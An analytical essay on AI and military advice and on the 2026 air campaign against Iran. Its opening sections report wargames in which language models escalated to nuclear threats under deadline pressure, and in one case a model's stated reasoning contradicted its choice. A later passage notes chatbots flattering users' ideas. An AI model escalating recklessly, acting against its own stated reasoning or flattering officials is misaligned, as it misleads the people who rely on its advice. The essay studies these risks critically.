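GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight appearances with a deadline, compared with one of six without. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Its wins also rose, from none of four to six of eight, but this change is less certain because it would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

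The deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks time pressure is the best explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

The models also behaved differently in the same scenario. In one about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

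The written reasoning was often perceptive. In one game Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. This is much better than the poor modelling of opponents in the 2024 tests, and it supports the objection that language models now understand a good deal about politics. But the reasoning did not always affect the decision. In another game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn moved to a strategic nuclear threat.

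### What the games show about real advice

The games are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons to a real government. No human players took the same roles, so the results don't show how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the game. The scenarios also put strong pressure on players to act. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the leaders was described as unpredictable. A model that acts aggressively in that role may be following its instructions well.

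The games had winners and losers, and most ended in outright victory for one side. A real government has to deal with the consequences of victory, including its allies' anger and its own dead. The simulation is therefore partly an example of a system pursuing the narrow goal it was given. It does not show that the same model would ignore those consequences if an officer asked about them.

Real advisers also don't choose the action, so a staff officer could reject a reckless suggestion, although automation bias makes that less certain. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games mainly as a way to study crises, provided researchers know where the models do and don't reason like people.

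The effect of framing probably matters for ordinary military advice. If a deadline in the scenario can make a cautious model aggressive, an officer who writes "we must decide by 0600" may get different advice from one who does not. A headquarters could easily check this by putting the same question to the model several times, with and without the deadline, and also from the adversary's side. If the recommendation changes, the staff should treat it as a result of how the question was posed.

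When Maven's users switch from one model to another, the advice could become more or less aggressive even if the facts, the mission and the officer's question stay the same. Accuracy tests would not detect this, because two models can report the same facts and recommend opposite actions.

When staff ask a model for courses of action, they could guard against the missing concessions by requiring at least one option that uses less force and one that does nothing, with the best case for each. This would put both options before the commander, who may still reject them.

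### Forecasting political events

Assessing the political effects of a strike requires a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprises. He argues that the necessary data are often unavailable because nobody could collect them, because secrecy or the law keeps them separate, or because an adversary's AI has planted false information. This argument does not measure how accurate current models are.

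Payne measured how accurately AI models forecast their opponents' moves, though only in games. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's forecasts of the next move were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but one with an average-sized error could miss an escalation from major conventional operations (80) to nuclear posturing (175).

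The worst forecasts came when a pattern broke. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat earlier and not followed through, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude was right about GPT-5.2's past behavior, but the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 was likely to do.

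Average scores can hide this weakness. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a ceasefire has a 3 percent chance of collapsing in any week. A model forecasts 3 percent every week for 100 weeks, and a ceasefire collapses in three of them. The model's score is about 0.03, which looks excellent, but it gave no warning of any of the three collapses.

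Before a strike, a commander also needs two forecasts, one of what will happen if the strike goes ahead and one of what will happen if it doesn't. Suppose a model puts the chance that talks collapse at 40 percent with the strike and 15 percent without it. The strike's estimated effect is then to raise that chance by 25 percentage points. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored afterwards, because the commander either strikes or doesn't. A model could therefore have a good record on public questions about elections and ceasefires and still be poor at estimating the effect of a strike.

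Even so, such forecasts may be better than the usual practice of writing down no estimate. A model can revise its forecast every hour, which would address one of the faults in human forecasting. Before major strikes, a command could have the model and its own staff record separate forecasts, then score those whose outcomes can be checked. After a few hundred entries, it would know whether either forecast short-term questions well. Large disagreements between them would show what to examine before approving a strike.

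## What large numbers of precise strikes can and cannot achieve

A commander can seldom know what one strike will do to a negotiation. The people who plan an air campaign are usually counting on the combined effect of thousands of strikes, and their case has four steps:

| Step | How AI can help | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker hits more correct targets | Finds objects, compares records, shortens planning | Current data and time to check |
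| The enemy loses capability faster than it can replace it | Finds moving launchers and repaired sites sooner | Munitions, and the enemy's stocks, factories and suppliers |
| The enemy cannot or will not continue | Little, beyond forecasting its reactions | What the enemy wants, and what it would lose by stopping |
| The attacker achieves its political aim | Almost nothing directly | A settled aim that bombing can achieve |

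AI mostly helps at the start of this chain. If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance of succeeding when the one before it does, all four succeed about 24 percent of the time. Software that chose targets perfectly would raise that to only 34 percent. In real wars, though, an attacker sometimes gets what it wants with a step missing. The Scud hunt of 1991 was a military failure, but it still helped keep Israel out of the war.

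### The course of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the same day. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the first 24 hours were nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" strikes on Iraq in 2003, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reported that US forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. By day 38, they had hit about 13,000 targets. If "strikes" and "targets" mean the same thing, the average pace fell from 500 a day in the first 11 days to about 280 a day after that.

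The administration declared success early. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that in April, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the previous night's strikes had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base" and that Iran could no longer build missiles, launchers or drones. A long pause followed, and by mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal.

The truce was breaking down by July. Iran said it had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf, after a warning shot hit a vessel on what it called an unauthorised route (Associated Press, *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack*, 2026). US aircraft then bombed the southern coast for about two weeks, until President Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. By early September the two countries were exchanging attacks again, although Trump's aides wanted to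 avoid escalation before the midterm elections (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, *Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify*, 2026).

The war was still going on in early December. Iran had struck at least 15 commercial ships in two weeks, and the fighting was the most intense since the summer, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable (CBS News' *Live Updates*).

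Trump argues that a US blockade is choking Iran's economy so effectively that he needs neither more bombing nor a deal. Central Command says it has redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade and, in recent months, guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf. These substantial results come mainly from the blockade and the escorts, and only indirectly from the strikes on 13,000 targets.

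### More targets, and a commander who stopped

AI most clearly affects the number of targets an attacker can find and process. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed. The article's headline, which describes AI as betraying the war, therefore overstates its evidence.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Outsiders can't know what the leaders privately believed, but Hegseth's April statement fits this criticism. Hegseth inferred from the destruction of factories that Iran had lost capabilities, and this turned out to be wrong.

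In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list for the two-week campaign around the strait was mostly exhausted. This account comes from Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. O'Connor, whose summary of the same report is less full, describes the list as covering targets in Iran. About 20 percent of the targets identified for Operation Epic Fury were still untouched. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, roughly 3,250 remained.

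The United States still had targets to bomb when Cooper recommended stopping. He thought the limited campaign had reached the limit of its effectiveness, and he saw no purpose in continuing it unless the government decided to return to major combat. A longer target list would not have settled whether to continue. It might even have obscured the question, since a command with new targets every morning has less reason to ask it.

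### Destroying weapons faster than Iran replaces them

Attrition depends on a simple balance:

change in stock = weapons built or bought − weapons fired − weapons destroyed

Every figure for Iran's ballistic missiles is uncertain. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) puts the prewar arsenal at between 2,500 and 6,000. About a month into the war, US sources told Reuters that a third of the arsenal was destroyed and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. In November, US officials estimated with low confidence that 1,500 to 2,500 missiles remained. A Western official separately told Bloomberg that Iran had at least 1,700 and was making about 50 a month, half the prewar rate (*Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly*, Israel National News, 2026).

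These figures, which many outlets repeated, come from two newspaper reports that may draw on the same intelligence. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) puts the remainder at half. At their extremes, the published ranges are consistent with anywhere from a quarter to all of the prewar stock remaining. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, called the public estimates "all over the map".

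Buried missiles make losses harder to count. A missile in a collapsed tunnel is out of action only until somebody digs it out, so analysts could count it as a loss in March but would have to remove it from the count if it had been dug out by November.

The bombing still seems to have set back Iran's missile program. If 1,700 missiles are half the old arsenal, Iran would need 34 months to rebuild the other half at 50 a month, and 17 months at its prewar rate. Lamson (2026) also argues that Iran faces severe challenges in rebuilding its missile and drone production. Croucher reports that Iran's biggest missile plants remain out of action, and that production continues with parts stockpiled before the war or bought abroad. The stockpile will run out, but strikes on Iran cannot reach the foreign suppliers, so sanctions and the blockade matter more for cutting off those parts than better detection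 does.

A government that slows its rate of fire can keep fighting for a long time with half an arsenal, so how much the strikes must destroy depends on how the enemy plans to use the rest. If Iran fired 50 missiles a day, 1,700 would last about five weeks. If it fired five a day and added 50 new ones each month, they would last about 17 months.

The attacker also depletes its own munitions. US forces used more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in four weeks, according to Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026). In May, CSIS projected that replacing heavily used munitions, including Tomahawks and Patriot interceptors, would take three to four years (Jacobson, *Trump says Iran war is going ‘extremely well’*, 2026). In July, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect US forces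 and allies. Software can stretch the supply of munitions by matching cheaper bombs to targets, but it also depletes that supply sooner by proposing targets faster.

### Why a weakened enemy may fight on

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied coercion in more than thirty air campaigns. Coercion means getting an enemy to give in while it can still fight. An attacker can try punishment, which makes civilians suffer until their government yields, or denial, which convinces the government that its military plan will fail. Pape found that punishment rarely works and that denial sometimes does.

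Denial works best against a plan that depends on a lot of visible equipment. Iraq's army in Kuwait in 1991 needed tanks, fuel and supply roads to hold its ground, and aircraft could destroy all three. Iran's plan requires much less equipment. Barbara Slavin of the Stimson Center told Jacobson that the Iranians "are betting that they can hold out longer than American consumers". To defeat that plan, the United States has to make the strait safe enough for ordinary shipping. Destroying 80 percent of the targets on a list may not be enough if the remaining drones, missiles and mines can still frighten shipowners.

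During the July strikes, US intelligence agencies judged that the attacks were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Iran's stance in December was consistent with that forecast.

The bombing does seem to have narrowed what Iran attempts. According to the New York Times report, Iranian officials have privately acknowledged that they lack the resources to attack US warships and do not want to resume full-scale combat. Iran also accepted a preliminary deal in June, after weeks of heavy bombing, but the deal is harder to credit to the bombing alone because higher fuel prices and the cost of the war gave Washington its own reasons to stop.

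Pape's theory has critics, and Kosovo is their best case. In 1999 Serbia withdrew its forces from the province after 78 days of NATO bombing and no ground invasion. Scholars still disagree about how much the bombing, the threat of an invasion and the loss of Russian support each contributed. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter's statistical study, *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), broadly supports Pape. They found that coercion succeeded more often when the target's military was vulnerable, but that how vulnerable its civilians were made no difference.

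Whether bombing makes a government give in also depends on how much is demanded of it. NATO wanted Serbia to leave one province, whereas Trump's stated objectives for Iran have included helping Iranians topple their leaders. A government that expects to lose power if it gives in has little reason to do so. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power, even with AI's help, failed yet again in Iran. That seems right for regime change and the strait, but too sweeping for missile production, which the bombing apparently cut by half.

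### Killing leaders

An attacker may hope to avoid slow attrition by killing the enemy's leaders. A former Israeli intelligence agent quoted by Jones and Kinsella (2026) claimed that killing Khamenei took only sixty seconds. O'Connor includes Khamenei among the targets that US and Israeli forces struck with Maven's help on the first day, but what the software contributed to finding him isn't public.

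Three well-known studies of killing or capturing leaders disagree, partly because they make different comparisons:

| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jenna Jordan, *When Heads Roll* (2009) | 298 cases of leadership targeting, against the normal rate at which groups collapse | Losing a leader did not make collapse more likely overall, and was often counterproductive against large, old or religious groups |
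| Patrick Johnston, *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) | Successful and failed attempts, 118 in all, against insurgent leaders | Success made the government more likely to win and reduced violence |
| Bryan Price, *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) | The lifespans of 207 terrorist groups | Groups that lost a leader ended sooner, but the effect was weaker in older groups |

A weakness of Jordan's comparison is that governments probably try hardest to kill the leaders of the strongest groups, which would survive longer anyway. Johnston reduces this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since chance often decides which succeed. His approach gives more convincing evidence of cause and effect, though a government that succeeds may also have better intelligence and be winning for that reason.

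None of the three studies examined states. A state has ministries, an army and usually a procedure for choosing the next leader, so it resembles the old, bureaucratic organisations that survive best. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, applied the hit-or-miss comparison to national leaders. It found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. However, most autocracies survived the loss, and most of the assassinations were not carried out by foreign air forces.

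Iran has followed the more common pattern so far. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Jacobson found no sign by late July that the government was losing its hold on power or changing its ideology. Richard Nephew, a scholar at Columbia University, said he had been convinced in January that the Islamic Republic was in its last period but no longer thought so. He thought the bombing seemed to strengthen the hardliners. Nine months in one country can't settle the academic dispute, and the system may still break down. But AI would mainly help an attacker find a leader, which the US and Israel did on the first day.

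### What the campaign achieved politically

Trump has given several objectives for the war, but 69 percent of Americans said in a July poll that he had not clearly explained them, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reopening the strait became an aim only because of the war.

| Aim | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Help Iranians topple their leaders | The government survived, under Khamenei's son |
| Destroy Iran's ballistic missile capability | An estimated 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left in November, with production at about half the old rate |
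| Prevent a nuclear weapon | The programme was damaged but not destroyed as of July |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Ships pass with US help, but Iran still attacks them |

The direct military cost had reached at least $37.5 billion by mid-July, and by the end of that month 18 US service members had died and 624 had been wounded. The economist Mark Zandi put the total cost for the first four months, including the effect on consumers, at $100 billion. Aaron David Miller of the Carnegie Endowment told Jacobson that "incomplete" would be the charitable grade, and that if the war ended at that point, it would be a major strategic defeat by the administration's own standards.

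A defender of the campaign could reasonably answer that the war isn't over, that Iran's navy and air defences are badly damaged, and that Iran would have many more missiles today without the bombing. But destroying factories doesn't directly offset what Iran gained. Hugh Daigle, a petroleum engineer at the University of Texas, told Jacobson that Iran now understands the leverage the strait gives it and will use it more readily in later disputes.

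Better AI advice might have helped before the war began, though Marcus doubts it in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, partly because chatbots tend to praise users' ideas. An official hoping for a quick victory could easily get a model to agree. Marcus's broader claim, that generative AI has never had a robust model of the world, is harder to defend now that models reason quite well about an opponent's motives. There seems to be no public record of whether anyone in Washington asked a model how the war would end, or what the response was.

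### Precise mass

Horowitz argues in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that cheap sensors, commercial electronics and AI guidance let armies have accurate weapons in large numbers, which he calls "precise mass". Armies no longer have to choose between many crude weapons and a few accurate ones, he argues. Weaker states can have precise mass too.

The main evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI reported that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, even though 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, failed to reach their targets. Sending several drones at the same target makes up for the failures. If each drone has a 30 percent chance of hitting, and the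 chances are independent, five drones aimed at one vehicle have an 83 percent chance of at least one hit.

Those losses did not produce a quick victory. Both armies had drones, so troops and vehicles on either side risked destruction when they gathered to attack, and the front moved slowly. Precise mass has been very effective at stopping advances but much less effective at making a government surrender. Ukraine kept fighting even though Russia launched thousands of long-range drones at it in some months of 2025.

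In the Gulf, the weaker side has the same technology. Iran makes the Shahed, the one-way attack drone that Russia has used against Ukraine. At commonly quoted prices, a Shahed costs about $35,000, and a Patriot interceptor used to shoot it down costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much. US forces have cheaper ways to stop drones and now intercept about a dozen a day. Iran has also brought down or destroyed many American drones, bringing US drone losses to 69.

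Even a good defence lets some attacks through, and a captain deciding whether to sail cares about those. A dozen interceptions a day comes to 168 in two weeks, during which Iran hit at least 15 ships. If drones made all of those hits and every intercepted drone would otherwise have hit a ship, the defence stopped about 92 percent. Both assumptions are rough because missiles and mines may have caused some of the damage and many drones would have missed.

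Iran's strikes on ships have been few compared with the US campaign, but they have had a large political effect. In late July, petrol in the United States cost about $1.15 a gallon more than before the war. Iran was threatening shipping that many countries depend on, and each successful attack made other shipowners more cautious. Striking the 9,000th target on a list has no comparable effect beyond the site of the strike.

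### Where volume and precision help

Large numbers of precise strikes are most directly useful in defence. Shooting down a drone protects a ship regardless of what the government in Tehran decides next. US forces destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week around the start of December, and each could have closed a shipping lane. AI can help spot and sort many incoming objects in seconds. The danger is a false alarm, like those that led Patriot crews to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

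Strikes on launchers also help when the attacker needs only a temporary effect. Cooper told officials that two weeks of bombing had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack vessels. By December the attacks were at their most intense since the summer, so the effect seems to have faded within months. That would be long enough to cover an evacuation or the passage of a convoy, but keeping a strait open for years requires continued strikes.

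The July strikes also hit capabilities that the United States would want to destroy before more complex operations, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say*. A strike can be useful preparation even if it changes nobody's mind, but its value then depends on whether the larger operation happens and makes sense.

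Precise strikes are probably most effective in offense when they support ground forces. In *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004), Pape compared air and ground forces to a hammer and anvil. Aircraft can see and destroy enemy troops who gather to stop an advancing army, and the army can defeat them piece by piece if they scatter to hide from the aircraft. In Afghanistan in 2001, US bombers and small teams of special forces helped local fighters drive the Taliban from Kabul within weeks, though the war that followed lasted twenty years. Software that finds more vehicles sooner makes air support more effective.

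The campaign in Iran was fought without an army on the ground. Arman Mahmoudian of the University of South Florida told Jacobson that stopping launches from deep inside the country would take a substantial ground force to seize territory, which would be a major escalation. Not sending troops may be a good decision, but it means that Iranian forces can scatter and hide without losing territory.

Saving staff helps in any kind of campaign. If about 20 people can run a targeting cell that once needed 2,000, as US Army exercises suggest, a commander can move many of the others to checking targets or studying what the enemy is likely to do next.

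### Why counting targets misleads

Feldstein told O'Connor that an excessive focus on how many targets the military struck had compromised its ability to secure a meaningful victory. Commanders need the number of targets struck to order munitions and schedule aircraft, but it is a poor measure of progress because it reflects the attacker's activity rather than the effect on the enemy.

The number of targets struck depends on how staff divide the enemy's forces and facilities into targets. A base with 12 buildings can count as one target or 12, and an empty guard post counts the same as a missile plant. Fixed buildings are easier to find than mobile launchers, so a command that wants a high count has a reason to prefer buildings, even when the launchers are doing the damage.

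The strike count can also rise because the damage does not last. If Iranian engineers repair a runway every week and US aircraft bomb it again every week, the command will have ten more strikes to report after ten weeks.

The percentage of listed targets struck can mislead, because the attacker writes the list. If staff identify 1,000 targets and strike 800, they have finished 80 percent. If new software then finds another 1,000 real targets, the figure drops to 40 percent, although the enemy is no stronger than it was the day before. Likewise, the 80 percent of Epic Fury targets struck by July measures how much of its own plan the command had completed.

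Measures of what the enemy can still do are more useful, though they have weaknesses too. Iran might fire fewer missiles because it has fewer, or because it is saving them. For the strait, Central Command could publish how many ships passed through each week and how many Iran hit. The 4,000 ships it says it has guided and the 15 that Iran struck cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate the share of ships hit. Matching weekly figures would show whether the passage is getting safer, which the count of 13,000 destroyed targets does not show.
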